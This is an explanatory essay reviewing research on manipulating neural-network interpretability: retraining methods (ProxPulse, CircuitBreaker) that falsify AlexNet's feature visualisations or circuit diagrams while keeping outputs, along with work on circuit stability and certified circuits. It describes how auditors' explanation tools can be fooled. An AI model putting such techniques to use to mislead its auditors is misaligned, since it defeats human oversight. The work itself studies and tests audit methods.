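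The group also tried two larger networks, using pictures of New York and Vienna as the targets. Accuracy fell from 82.284% to 82.27% for one late layer of ResNet-152, and from 76.9% to 76.52% for a layer of DenseNet-201. Both kinds of picture changed in the channels the group printed, though one of the ResNet-152 channels kept a synthetic picture unlike the others. All the evidence in the 2024 preprint on how ProxPulse affects circuits comes from AlexNet.

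ProxPulse is easy to detect, because an auditor who looked at a few channels would see the same picture repeatedly, which doesn't happen in an ordinary layer. An auditor who checked only one channel, however, might find that its two kinds of picture agreed. The experiment therefore shows that agreement between the two kinds of picture doesn't guarantee that either is right. It also made a good test for circuits, because it left the layer's pictures with almost no information about the individual channels.

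### The circuit behind conv5:37

The group drew the circuit for conv5:37 in the original AlexNet and again after retraining conv5. The diagrams show only the top four channels in each earlier layer.

The head's synthetic picture had changed completely in colour and texture. But at least two of the four channels in each earlier layer were the same in both diagrams, and most of those had kept their pictures. Among them were conv1:20, conv1:37, conv2:12 and conv2:107.

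Two out of four is far more overlap than chance would produce. AlexNet's first layer has 64 channels, and the probability that two random sets of four would share at least two channels is below 2%. In conv3, which has 384 channels, it is about 0.05%.

However, up to half of the channels in each layer could be new, which a person comparing the two diagrams would notice. Some of these changes may matter little, since a channel that drops from fourth place to fifth disappears from the diagram even if its score has barely changed.

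The group aimed the retraining at conv5, but its effects reached earlier layers too. One of the surviving channels, conv3:151, had a new picture that closely resembled the head's. This channel did not have the strongest connection to the head, so it probably doesn't account for the whole change.

The diagram of the retrained network therefore combined a false picture of the head with mostly unchanged pictures of the channels leading to it. A careful reader might have noticed that the pictures of the channels no longer fit the picture of the head. But relying on this would be risky, because people are good at inventing a connection between a few textures and a strange image.

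### Why pruning brings the old picture back

Both diagrams came from unpruned networks (a share kept of 1). The group then pruned the retrained network to a share of 0.3, keeping the kernels with the highest scores for conv5:37, and optimized a new image for the head. The result looked like the head's picture in the original AlexNet, and the patterns that ProxPulse had added were almost gone.

Nanfack and colleagues take this as confirmation that ProxPulse makes only a minor modification to the network. They don't explain in detail why pruning should remove it, but the scoring method suggests a reason. A kernel scores high if it matters to the head on ordinary photographs. A response planted to capture the optimization can be very strong on unusual images and still contribute little on a typical photograph.

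Here is a simplified case with invented numbers, in which the head adds up two inputs and each kernel is a single weight:

| Kernel | Weight | Typical input on photographs | Score | Highest input optimization can reach | Contribution there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Planted | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 100 | 20 |

In the full network, the planted kernel can add 20 to the head's activation and the original kernel only 3, so the optimized image shows whatever the planted kernel responds to. But the planted kernel's score is 0.02, so pruning removes it first. The optimization can then raise the activation only through the original kernel, and the old picture comes back.

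The same reasoning can apply to the top photographs. ProxPulse needs to raise a channel's activation on only a few photographs to fill its top ten, and so few have little influence on an average over thousands.

Pruning to 0.3 changed the picture back to the original. Removing most of the kernels could change the picture by itself, but random damage would be much more likely to produce a third picture than to restore the original.

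The group repeated the test with conv4:2 in the network whose conv4 they had retrained, extracting its circuit with three different shares of kernels kept. Again, conv4:2's picture changed completely in the full network, at least half the channels in each layer remained in the circuit, and keeping fewer kernels weakened the planted pattern.

An auditor might therefore be able to detect the alteration without the original network. The auditor would make a channel's picture in the full network and again after pruning, and be suspicious if the two were very different. Nanfack and colleagues note that the modification is visible at low and moderate shares.

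Anyone relying on this would first need to know how often the two pictures differ in unaltered networks. For instance, pruning could remove one of the meanings of a polysemantic channel, which would change the picture even if nobody had altered the network. The group also found that AlexNet's circuits reproduce their heads best at shares above 0.5, and 0.3 is below that range. Finally, the group judged the returned pictures by eye, for two heads.

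### How much the stable scores prove

For a broader test, the group chose ten conv5 channels at random and extracted a circuit for each from the original and the retrained network. They compared the two rankings of kernel scores with Kendall's tau and plotted the average, then did the same for ten heads in conv4. They describe the rankings as "strongly correlated" for conv5 and the correlations as "high" for conv4, but give no figures in the text.

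This is better evidence than the diagrams because it covers all the kernels and doesn't depend on anyone judging a picture. But tau is insensitive to changes at the top of a ranking, so the few kernels that determine a diagram's contents could change places without changing tau much. The diagrams for conv5:37 and conv4:2 partly make up for this, since they show only the top of the ranking.

Ten heads are also a small sample of the 256 channels in each of these layers. And the preprint has no comparison with harmless fine-tuning for the kernel scores, though Nanfack and colleagues had made one for image rankings in their work on photographs. Without it, one can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement between the two score rankings comes from ProxPulse rather than from further training of any kind.

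A larger problem is that ProxPulse was not designed to change the scores. It trains the network to respond to two photographs while keeping its outputs, and the easiest way to do both may well leave most of the kernels roughly unchanged. Each conv5 head has only 256 kernels of its own, and all the other kernels that feed into it are in earlier layers.

The scores could still have changed somewhat, because an earlier kernel's score depends on the gradient, which passes through the head's own kernels. So the high correlation isn't trivial. It shows that circuits can survive an alteration that ruins the pictures of a whole layer, though they might still not survive one aimed at them, which the group tried next.

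Nanfack and colleagues wrote in the preprint's introduction that circuits of this kind "can be highly robust" to ProxPulse. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they claim only "some robustness", which fits the evidence better.

### Whether the channels themselves changed

All of this assumes that ProxPulse falsified the pictures of channels that still detect what they did before. Bareeva and colleagues question that assumption in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. ProxPulse penalizes changes to the network's final outputs but not to its internal activations, so they argue that it is unclear whether the retraining changed only the explanations or also the channels. If a channel now detects something different, its new picture may be correct.

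Retraining can preserve a network's outputs without preserving its channels. Suppose a channel in the next layer subtracts one conv4 channel from another. If the two have activations of 5 and 2 on some photograph, the result is 3. If retraining adds 10 to both, the activations become 15 and 12, and the result is still 3. The layers after that receive exactly what they did before, but the photograph may now rank near the top for both conv4 channels. ProxPulse pushes all the channels in a layer towards the same two photographs, so such a shared addition is quite possible. Training can also adjust the later layers to cancel any changes that the subtraction doesn't remove.

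Whether this happened is partly visible in the rankings of images. The averages correspond to these shares of swapped pairs:

| Retraining | Kendall's tau | Pairs of images that swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv5, no fooling loss | 0.969 | 1.6% |
| AlexNet conv5, ProxPulse | 0.746 | 12.7% |
| AlexNet conv4, ProxPulse | −0.276 | 63.8% |
| ResNet-50 early layer, ProxPulse | −0.377 | 68.9% |

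For conv4, the objection seems correct. If the retraining had replaced each channel with an unrelated one, about half of the pairs would have swapped, but well over half did. On average, the new order is therefore closer to the reverse of the old order than to the old order. Nanfack and colleagues accept that the channels' behaviour probably changed in this layer. The new pictures of conv4 channels therefore can't count as false just because they differ from the old ones. The same applies to the early layer of ResNet-50, where the reversal was even stronger.

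The conv5 result gives the objection much less support. About seven in eight pairs kept their order, while the top photographs changed more than under either earlier attack. That is roughly what one would expect if the retraining had mainly altered the peak of each channel's activations. The group calls the changes to these channels minor, but this slightly understates them, since eight times as many pairs swapped as in harmless fine-tuning.

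An average can also hide large changes in individual channels, such as the change in conv5:9 under push-down. The case that conv5:37 kept its old role would be stronger if that channel's own tau were reported. Without it, the best evidence is that the channel's old picture returned after pruning. This is reasonable evidence, but it relies on the kind of picture that ProxPulse had just shown to be easy to falsify.

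Bareeva and colleagues also tested ProxPulse on the "wolf spider" output that they had altered with their own method, again with a Dalmatian as the target. They were checking a second criticism, that ProxPulse creates a region of images with high activations but doesn't build a path to it from the noise where the optimization starts, so the optimization isn't guaranteed to reach it.

It did not in their test. They tried two balances between changing the picture and preserving the outputs, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 69.03% with the first and to 58.51% with the second. Neither picture looked much like a Dalmatian, and the first no longer looked much like a spider either. Its CLIP similarity to "an image of a dalmatian" rose only from 0.23 to 0.24.

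These losses are much larger than those Nanfack and colleagues reported. The choice of target probably explains part of the difference. ProxPulse is supposed to preserve the network's outputs, and a category score is one of them, so changing its picture conflicts directly with that aim, whereas a channel inside the network can change while later layers compensate. Bareeva and colleagues were also comparing ProxPulse with their own method, on a single unit. Their test shows that ProxPulse doesn't work everywhere, but it casts little doubt on the AlexNet results, where nearly all the channels in a layer got new pictures.

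Their test does not support the worry about altered channels. They measured how well the wolf spider output separated wolf spiders from everything else, using a score that is 1 if every photograph of a wolf spider activates the output more than any other photograph does. The score was 1.00 both before and after retraining, with both balances. The output therefore kept its function, as one would expect because the penalty protects outputs directly, so the result is weak evidence about the channels in conv4.

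The conv4 result also makes the circuits' stability look less reassuring. If the channels in that layer changed so much, a good explanation of them should probably have changed too, yet the kernel rankings for the ten conv4 heads stayed highly correlated. Heo and colleagues mention heatmap methods whose output changed little after a network's parameters were scrambled, and that stability was not considered a strength.

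This can happen because the score ignores signs. Suppose the sign of every weight in a head's own kernels is reversed. Apart from the constant bias, the head's activation before the network sets negative values to zero also changes sign. Ranking images by their average activation at that point then gives exactly the opposite order, so tau is −1. But every product of a weight and its gradient keeps its size, both in the head's kernels and in all the earlier ones, so the scores don't change and the method selects exactly the same circuit.

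Nothing suggests that ProxPulse changed conv4 so neatly, but a milder change, in which the same kernels remain important but combine differently, would fit both results. It's also possible that the ten heads were among the channels that changed least, since the tau of −0.276 is an average over the whole layer. One could test this by measuring tau for each head and comparing it with how well that head's kernel ranking survived.

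## A retrained AlexNet whose circuits change while the explained channel keeps its role

Nanfack and colleagues designed a second kind of retraining, CircuitBreaker, to attack circuits directly. It was meant to lower the rank of the kernels in earlier layers that had ranked highest for the circuit head, without changing the network's outputs, the head's behaviour or its synthetic picture.

The group altered AlexNet separately for each of ten heads in conv3, ten in conv4 and ten in conv5. They extracted the head's circuit before and after with Hamblin's pruning method, and drew the diagrams with a kept share of 0.6. The result was the reverse of ProxPulse's. The head looked much as it had before, but most of the channels meant to explain it were new.

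### Two plausible diagrams for conv5:2

The group interprets the circuit for conv5:2 as a detector for round objects with a vertical axis. This channel's top photographs included mosques and a teapot. In the original diagram, conv3:225 and conv3:322 seem to contribute the round outline, and conv3:112 seems to contribute the axis.

The diagram drawn after CircuitBreaker shares few channels with the original. The picture of conv5:2 changed more than those of the other heads the group discusses, but it still contains a circular outline, and circles became more prominent in the new pictures. The group finds both diagrams plausible, so someone who saw only the new one would have little reason to doubt it.

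This is the researchers' own judgement of a few circuits, and it's hard to interpret because a false diagram could easily look convincing. But if the retrained network builds conv5:2 out of the new channels, the pictures of those channels should show circles.

Drawing the circuits at other shares did not change the result. The group also tried one head in an early layer of ResNet-50. The head's picture still somewhat resembled the original, but the channels before it were largely different.

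### What the group measured

| Measure | What the group compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Head behaviour | The head's activations in the pruned network and in a full network | Altered circuits correlate about as well as unaltered ones, especially at shares above 0.5 |
| Accuracy | ImageNet accuracy before and after | No practical drop from 56.52% |
| Kernel ranking | Attribution scores in the original and the altered network | The correlation falls from near 1 to about 0.6 |
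| Pictures | Old and new synthetic pictures, using CLIP | The ratio is mostly below 1 in earlier layers and about 1 for the heads |

Accuracy is weak evidence here, because it depends little on any single channel in AlexNet. The claim that the head kept its role therefore depends on the first measure, the correlation between the head's activations in the pruned network and its activations at a share of 1. The main account doesn't specify which network provides the second set.

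If the correlation compares the new circuit with the retrained network, a high value shows only that the circuit is faithful to that network. The head could have switched from responding to domes to responding to dogs without lowering the correlation. If the comparison is with the original AlexNet, a high value shows that the head still responds to much the same photographs. The plot captions name the original network, so the second reading is more likely, but the two accounts don't quite match.

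Even on that reading, none of the four measures covers the photographs that activate the head most. ProxPulse had replaced the top-activating photographs in conv5 without disturbing most of the overall ranking, so a high correlation over a large set of photographs doesn't rule out a change in which photographs rank highest.

### How far the ranking fell

The abstract of the 2026 version gives the figure of about 0.6 without specifying the experiment. The group also reported a Kendall's tau of around 0.6 when they altered many circuits together, and described that attack as less effective than the separate ones. The separate attacks may therefore have pushed the correlation below 0.6. The group calls the rankings after those attacks "weakly correlated" with the originals, which also suggests a lower value.

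At a tau of 0.6, four in five pairs of kernels are still in their old order, but a diagram of the most important kernels can still change completely. Suppose a circuit search ranks 1,000 kernels, and retraining moves the top 100 to the bottom without otherwise changing the order. Then 90,000 of the 499,500 pairs flip and tau is 0.64. At a share of 0.6, the old and new circuits each contain 600 kernels and have 500 in common, while diagrams of the top 100 kernels before and after retraining have none in common.

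CircuitBreaker targeted exactly those top-ranked kernels, so the diagrams probably exaggerate how much of each circuit changed. This is as much a weakness of the diagrams as of the attack, since people read the diagrams.

The head's own kernels were an exception, as their ranking largely survived. The group calls this reasonable without elaborating. Presumably a head that has to preserve its behaviour must keep weighting its immediate inputs in much the same way, while the kernels further back can change more freely.

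### A ratio that cannot fall below 1

A lower rank correlation wouldn't matter much if channels had merely traded places, with each old picture turning up under a new number. The group's fourth measure was meant to rule this out. For each synthetic picture in the altered network, they describe it as

ratio = highest similarity to any old picture in the layer / similarity to the channel's own old picture

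The channel's own old picture is one of the old pictures in the layer, so the top of this fraction can't be smaller than the bottom. If a new picture has a similarity of 0.80 to its own predecessor and 0.90 to some other channel's, the ratio is 1.125. If its own predecessor is the best match, the ratio is exactly 1. Yet the group reports that most values were below 1, so the calculation must have differed from the description. There are at least three ways it could have:

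| Possible correction | A value below 1 means | A value of 1 for the head means |
|---|---|---|
| The fraction is upside down | Another channel's old picture is a better match than the channel's own | The head's own old picture is still the best match |
| The search leaves out the channel itself | The channel's own old picture is the best match | The head's old picture matches no better than some other channel's |
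| The search covers only pictures in the old diagram | Nothing in the old diagram matches as well as the channel's own old picture | Nothing, because the old diagram has only one head |

An upside-down fraction fits the group's interpretation best. The group takes low values in the earlier layers as a sign that the pictures there changed, and the value of 1 as a sign that the heads' pictures didn't. If the search left out the channel itself, low values would mean that the pictures stayed the same, but then a value of 1 for the heads would be strange. A search limited to the old diagram would support the group's claim about the earlier layers but provide no evidence about the heads. The printed diagrams are better evidence that the heads kept their pictures, though they cover only a few heads.

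### Thirty circuits at once

Altering one circuit at a time works for an attacker who knows which channel an auditor will examine. To test whether the attack could target many circuits at once, the group retrained AlexNet a single time against the first 30 heads in conv4. Accuracy fell to 55.83%, and the heads' behaviour was again well preserved at moderate and high shares.

However, the circuits changed less. One of the two circuits the group printed changed somewhat, most visibly in conv2, and the other barely changed. The group concludes that it becomes harder to manipulate several circuits together without losing accuracy.

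A likely reason is that heads in the same layer share many early kernels. An edge detector in conv1 may rank high for most of the 30 heads, and the retraining has to lower its rank for all of them while keeping them all working. Conv4 has 256 channels, so disguising the whole layer would be much harder. ProxPulse, by contrast, changed nearly all of a layer's pictures at once.

That is somewhat reassuring for an auditor who picks channels at random, but less so for one who goes straight to a channel known to be sensitive, because the developer can guess that choice too.

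### What a new circuit could mean

The four measures don't establish that the old circuit was true and the new one is false, although the group's description of CircuitBreaker as fooling the interpretation suggests this.

The kernels that produced the channel's response before the retraining may still produce it, but with attribution scores that are too low, while other kernels have scores that are too high. This is possible because the attribution score treats each weight separately and ignores signs. Suppose two earlier channels always have the same activation and feed a later channel through weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions cancel on every photograph, but each kernel still gets a high score, and both could appear in the diagram as dark lines.

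The head's preserved behaviour limits this explanation. The head still responds properly after pruning at a share of 0.6, which deletes the lowest-ranked 40% of the kernels. In the example with 1,000 kernels, the old top 100 fell out of the circuit, so the head would have failed if it still relied on them. A kernel that drops from fifth place to five-hundredth disappears from the diagram but stays in the circuit. CircuitBreaker could therefore have made the diagrams misleading, but it can hardly have done the same to the pruned circuits if they still reproduce their heads' responses.

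The retrained network may instead compute the feature by a new route. The score estimates how much the head depends on a kernel, and one direct way to lower it is to reduce that dependence. If training did this and shifted the computation to other kernels, the old and new circuits would each be correct for their own network.

Alternatively, the original AlexNet may always have contained several sets of kernels that could reproduce the head about equally well. If so, the scores happened to rank one set highest, and a small change to the weights was enough to put another first. Neither diagram would then have shown the only circuit for conv5:2. The group's conclusion partly supports this explanation, since it mentions a lack of uniqueness as well as stability.

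The difference matters to an auditor. Suppose the old circuit for some channel included a detector for skin colour and the new one doesn't. If the new explanation is false, the network still uses the detector and the auditor will miss it. If the network now computes the channel differently, it no longer uses that detector, though it might get the same information elsewhere. If several circuits are equally good, the detector may still be contributing, so a single diagram that omits it isn't enough to reassure the auditor.

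I would expect the real answer to be a mixture, and a different one for different heads.

### Removing the old and the new kernels

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with an experiment. They would delete the kernels that belong only to the old circuit, and separately those that belong only to the new one, from both networks, and check whether the head still responds as it should after each deletion.

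| Explanation | Original network, old kernels removed | Original network, new kernels removed | Altered network, old kernels removed | Altered network, new kernels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new circuit is false | Head fails | Head works | Head fails | Head works |
| The network uses a new route | Head fails | Head works | Head works | Head fails |
| Several circuits were always equally good | Head works | Head works | Head works | Head works |

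In the last row, the head should fail once both groups are gone, unless there is yet another route.

Two circuits that each keep 60% of the kernels must have at least a third of their kernels in common, so the groups that differ may be small. Smaller circuits would be easier to separate, but AlexNet's circuits reproduce their heads less well when they keep few kernels. The experimenter would have to delete each group as a whole, because removing one kernel from a cancelling pair would do damage that removing both would not. Deleting an equal number of kernels with middling scores would show how much harm deletion does in general.

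None of the group's four measures includes this test, and nobody appears to have published it for circuits altered in this way. It can be run with the group's existing networks and kernel lists, without further training.

### How much circuits change in ordinary retraining

Calling the change adversarial also requires knowing how much a circuit changes without an attack. The 2026 abstract describes the correlation as starting from "near-perfect" but doesn't specify what was compared. A network compared with itself would score exactly 1. Nanfack's group had used harmless fine-tuning as a baseline for image rankings. The equivalent for kernels would be to retrain AlexNet in the same way and for the same time, but without requiring the top kernels to lose their rank.

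ProxPulse can partly stand in for a harmless fine-tuning control, because it retrained the model for a different purpose and the kernel rankings stayed strongly correlated with the originals. Harmless fine-tuning would probably change the rankings even less, so most of the drop in correlation under CircuitBreaker likely came from its training objective rather than from further training as such.

Studies of fine-tuning for new tasks show larger changes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that 139 of AlexNet's 256 conv5 channels (54.4%) still detected the same concept after researchers retrained the network from ImageNet's objects to Places, a collection of scenes. When they retrained from Places to ImageNet, 135 (52.7%) did. Old and new concepts often had similar colours or textures, and some channels changed more than once during retraining. One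 detected "white", then "crystalline", and finally waterfalls.

So nearly half the channels in a layer can change their meaning without an attacker. But these networks were learning a different task, while CircuitBreaker retrained AlexNet to keep its old outputs. The figures are also for channels rather than circuits, and a circuit can change while all its channels keep their meanings.

The closest evidence about connections comes from language models. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on arithmetic and other mathematical problems that the models had been bad at, and extracted a circuit at intervals during training. The circuits' components mostly stayed the same. The connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components in the three tasks compared, and the changes became smaller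 as training went on.

Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning only added some components to the existing circuit. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to those studies' use of tasks that the models could already solve. AlexNet under CircuitBreaker is closer to those earlier cases, because it had nothing new to learn. If the pattern carries over, its circuits should have kept most of their old parts under ordinary retraining, and the disappearance of so many top channels would be unusual.

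The results for the early layers are consistent with this. These layers changed very little in Wang's models, whereas CircuitBreaker disturbed the kernel rankings in the layers before the head. I give this comparison little weight because the networks and extraction methods are so different. Certificates like those of Anani and colleagues don't provide the missing baseline either, because they cover edits to the concept dataset, not changes to the weights.

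### Many circuits for one copying mechanism

Evidence from language models supports the possibility that several circuits were equally good from the start. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models without changing any weights, and found that circuits with quite different connections did the same job.

In their main task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should copy the earlier sequence by answering D. The rule is the same whatever the words are. The researchers drew the words from four bands, from rarer to more common, and added a mixed control. For each model and condition, they sampled three fresh sets of words and extracted a circuit from each. Their search removed a connection if replacing its signal with one from a scrambled prompt barely changed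 the output.

They compared the circuits' connections using the Jaccard coefficient. In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same band averaged only 0.385, and pairs from different bands averaged 0.366. The small gap was statistically reliable in all five models. Someone who compared only the diagrams could have concluded that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words.

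To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections that appeared in all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own band

In the largest model, the extra connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points outside it, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency for any model was 81%, so connections supposedly specific to rare words were nearly as useful for common ones.

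In all the models but the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuits. When the researchers swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, the output of those same models followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time.

Repeated extractions from a single band also varied. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three extractions. But a circuit from one extraction was about as accurate on the words used for another as on its own words, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the models.

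To check that the test could detect different mechanisms, the researchers built a case where the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt determines which of two rules applies. Under one rule the model copies from the prompt, and under the other it ignores the prompt and answers from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those seven, removing components directly confirmed that copying depended on attention and that the memorized table depended on other processing blocks.

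In those six, the average Jaccard coefficient was 0.789 between two circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so the extra connections for one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a real difference, at least in a small model built to contain one.

The language-model experiment makes it risky to infer a new mechanism from a new diagram, as one might after CircuitBreaker. But it doesn't show that AlexNet's old and new circuits are equivalent, because it kept the models' weights fixed and so could not have created a new route, whereas CircuitBreaker deliberately changed the weights.

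Hamblin and colleagues' control with randomly split photographs suggests that AlexNet's circuits may also vary less from one extraction to the next. But a search that keeps returning the same circuit can still miss others that work just as well.

"Equally good" is also ambiguous. Suppose a head needs any three of four similar inputs. Four different circuits would each be sufficient, although the network has only one mechanism with a spare part. Another network might have two complete, separate routes to the head. Deleting all of one circuit, including the kernels it shares with the others, would stop the head in the first network but not in the second. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit both cases, and that only targeted removal of several circuits could provide specific evidence for separate routes.

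Their transfer test would be easy to adapt to AlexNet. The adapted test would identify the kernels in the altered network's circuit, keep the same kernels in the original network with their original weights, and delete the rest. If the head still worked, the new circuit was available before CircuitBreaker and the retraining had only changed its rank. If the head failed there but worked in the altered network, the retraining had built something new.

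The test would have to keep individual kernels rather than whole channels. In the language models, keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points, enough to make a badly incomplete circuit look nearly faithful. Keeping whole channels in AlexNet could likewise make almost any list of channels appear to work.

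## Circuits with a proof of stability

When several circuits can do the same job equally well, the one a researcher finds depends on details of the search, such as the choice of images or prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. A component matters more for some inputs than for others, so the search averages each component's effect over the sampled inputs and keeps the components with the highest averages. When two components have nearly equal averages, a slightly different sample can reverse their order and change the circuit.

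They tested this on three language models. For each of three tasks, they drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts and extracted a circuit from each. They also reworded prompts and changed the search settings. Nearly all of these changes made the circuits highly unstable. Gradient estimates were only part of the cause, because the effects of connections in GPT-2 Small still varied widely from one prompt to the next when they measured every connection exactly.

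Anani and colleagues deal with this problem in image classifiers by discarding every channel whose place in the circuit depends on the sample. They then prove that a limited number of edits to the concept dataset, each adding, removing or replacing one image, can't change the decisions about the remaining channels.

### A thousand searches and a vote

The method works with any circuit search. In the main experiments, the search scores 3,840 channels in ResNet-101, a deep image classifier, and keeps the highest-scoring share of each layer. The best results came from scoring channels by relevance, an attribution score averaged over the images. The procedure for one category is:

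1. Take 50 photographs of the category and delete each one with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Run the search on the remaining photographs and record which channels it picks.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, with new random deletions each time.
4. Include the channels that the search picks more than 95% of the time, exclude those that it picks less than 5% of the time, and abstain on the rest.

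Suppose the search picks one channel 990 times, a second 600 times and a third 12 times. The method includes the first, abstains on the second and excludes the third. The final circuit also leaves out any channel on which the method abstains. It keeps every connection between the included channels, so in these experiments the vote selects channels but not kernels.

A thousand runs only estimate how often the search would pick a channel. The method therefore needs a margin for error to keep the chance of even one wrong decision among the 3,840 below 0.1%. In practice, a channel needs about 98% of the votes.

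Repeating the search adds little computing time because each photograph's scores, which take the most time to compute, can be reused in every run. With reuse, 1,000 searches took 2.4 seconds per category instead of 17 minutes.

### How the proof works

If someone replaces one of the 50 photographs, 60% of the runs give the same result for both datasets, because the random deletion removes that photograph. In the worst case, the edit reverses the vote in the other 40%. A channel that had 95% of the votes still has at least 55%, which is a majority.

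With two replacements, the deletion removes both photographs in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the runs. The other 64% could all change, which might leave the channel with 31%. In general, a majority is safe as long as

τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ 0.5

where τ is the required share of votes, p_del is the probability of deleting each image, and r is the number of edits. Solving for r and rounding down gives the number of edits that the certificate covers:

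r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

For τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, the fraction is 1.17, so r = 1. The main results for image classifiers therefore come with a guarantee against a change to one image in 50. To cover more edits, the method has to delete more images in each run:

| Edits covered at τ = 0.95 | Lowest deletion rate | Average left from 50 images | Average left from 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
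| 1 | 55.0% | 22.5 | 450 |
| 5 | 88.7% | 5.6 | 113 |
| 11 | 94.7% | 2.6 | 53 |
| 59 | 99.0% | 0.5 | 10 |

With more images of the concept, Anani and colleagues could give a stronger guarantee. With 50 images and a fixed circuit size, accuracy fell sharply once they tried to cover more than about three edits, and the method abstained on half to three quarters of the channels. With 500 images, accuracy held steady up to 11 edits. With 1,000, circuits certified against 59 edits were still more accurate than ordinary ones.

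Anani and colleagues prove that no included channel loses its majority and no excluded channel gains one. This is less than their theorem states, and less than they promise in their plain-language summary, that the selected circuit "will not change". A channel that starts with 96% of the votes could fall to 56% after one edit. It would still have a majority, but someone who reran the whole procedure on the edited dataset would require 95% again and drop the channel. A channel on which the method abstained could also pass after the edit.

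A higher deletion rate would narrow this gap. At a rate of 99%, one edit can change a channel's share by at most one percentage point, so a channel with a share above 96% would still pass the 95% test after the edit. A rate that high would require far more than 50 images, and channels just below the threshold could still cross it.

The proof also uses no information about how the search works, so it applies to any search. For the same reason, the certificate can't show that a circuit is right. For example, a search that returned the same ten channels for every set of images would get a perfect certificate.

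### What the accuracy figures measure

To test the certified circuits, Anani and colleagues set all channels outside a circuit to zero and counted how often the remaining network predicted that circuit's category. They did this for 100 ImageNet categories and for four collections of unusual images, one of which covers only six categories. The table gives the results for relevance scoring, with the share of channels kept in brackets.

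| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (0.70) | 95% (0.34) |
| ImageNet-A: natural photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (0.40) | 94% (0.34) |
| OOD-CV: objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% (0.40) | 93% (0.27) |
| ImageNet-C: blurred photographs | 57% | 72% (0.70) | 92% (0.42) |
| ImageNet-O: objects outside ImageNet's categories | 81% | 93% (0.70) | 98% (0.42) |

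The certified circuits are smaller than the ordinary ones and score higher on every collection. The scores for both kinds may be inflated, because each reported score is the best over all the circuit sizes tried, and the ImageNet scores use the same photographs that produced the circuits. Since this applies to both kinds, it doesn't explain the difference between them.

A more serious problem is that every test image for the crocodile circuit is labeled "crocodile", so a network that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100%. Removing channels could bias a network toward that answer, because many of the removed channels carry evidence for other categories. This would also explain how a third of a network can be so much more accurate than the whole.

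The appendix to a preprint of the paper also reports each circuit's accuracy on images from all the other categories. The full network scored 83%, the ordinary circuits 67% and the certified circuits 1%. Anani and colleagues take the 1% as a sign that each certified circuit is specific to its category. But a network that always answered "crocodile" would score 0%, so this measure can't rule out the problem either. Neither measure gives a false-positive rate, which would be the share of other images that the crocodile circuit labels "crocodile".

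The ImageNet-O results come closest to one. The pictures in ImageNet-O show objects outside ImageNet's categories, so any label the network gives is wrong. The 98% is presumably how often a circuit gives the ImageNet category that the picture is filed under in the dataset. If so, a higher score means more false positives, and the certified circuits did worst.

The circuits also do badly as explanations of the network's behaviour. On ImageNet-A, the full network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so they must disagree on at least 87% of the images. A faithful circuit would reproduce the network's mistakes. The certified circuits may have isolated real evidence for the category that other channels normally outweigh. That would be useful to know, but showing it would require mixing pictures of crocodiles with other pictures and testing whether the circuit's crocodile score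 separates them.

The gains also depend on the scoring method and the network. When the search ranked channels by their average activation instead, certification raised ImageNet accuracy only from 80% to 82%. In a vision transformer, the peak accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points. In GPT-2 Small, where the group certified individual connections, the certified circuits matched or exceeded the ordinary ones and reached high accuracy with fewer connections.

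The strict threshold seems to matter, because the certified circuits scored higher than circuits chosen by a simple majority vote. The majority vote, which included every channel picked in more than half of the 1,000 runs, still improved on a single search. The channels with split votes were therefore lowering the score. The group thinks these channels represent irrelevant features, but they might equally let the network recognise something else.

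The evidence for stability itself is better. Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure 40 times on the same images with different random deletions, and the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard coefficient of 0.973. When they searched again from scratch on the unusual images, the new certified circuits generally overlapped more with the ImageNet ones than ordinary circuits did, and the overlap varied less between categories. ImageNet-O was the exception, with large variation for both methods. This stability across datasets is an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee, because these datasets differ from ImageNet by far more than one image.

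### Proving that a circuit agrees with its network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proofs to check whether a given circuit stays close to the full network when the image changes slightly or when the removed parts take other values. Researchers normally check this on a handful of images, so they don't know whether it holds for the images in between.

Suppose a network computes x + max(0, x − 1) from a single input x, and a proposed circuit keeps only the first term. The two agree exactly at x = 0.95. If x can vary by 0.1 in either direction, it can reach 1.05, where the network gives 1.10 and the circuit gives 1.05. The circuit would pass a check at 0.95, but an attempt to prove that the difference never exceeds 0.02 over this range would fail.

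The first guarantee, input robustness, requires

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every image z within ε of a reference image

f_G is the full network's score for the correct category, f_C is the circuit's score with the removed parts held at fixed values (usually zero), and δ is the permitted difference. "Within ε" means no pixel value changes by more than ε.

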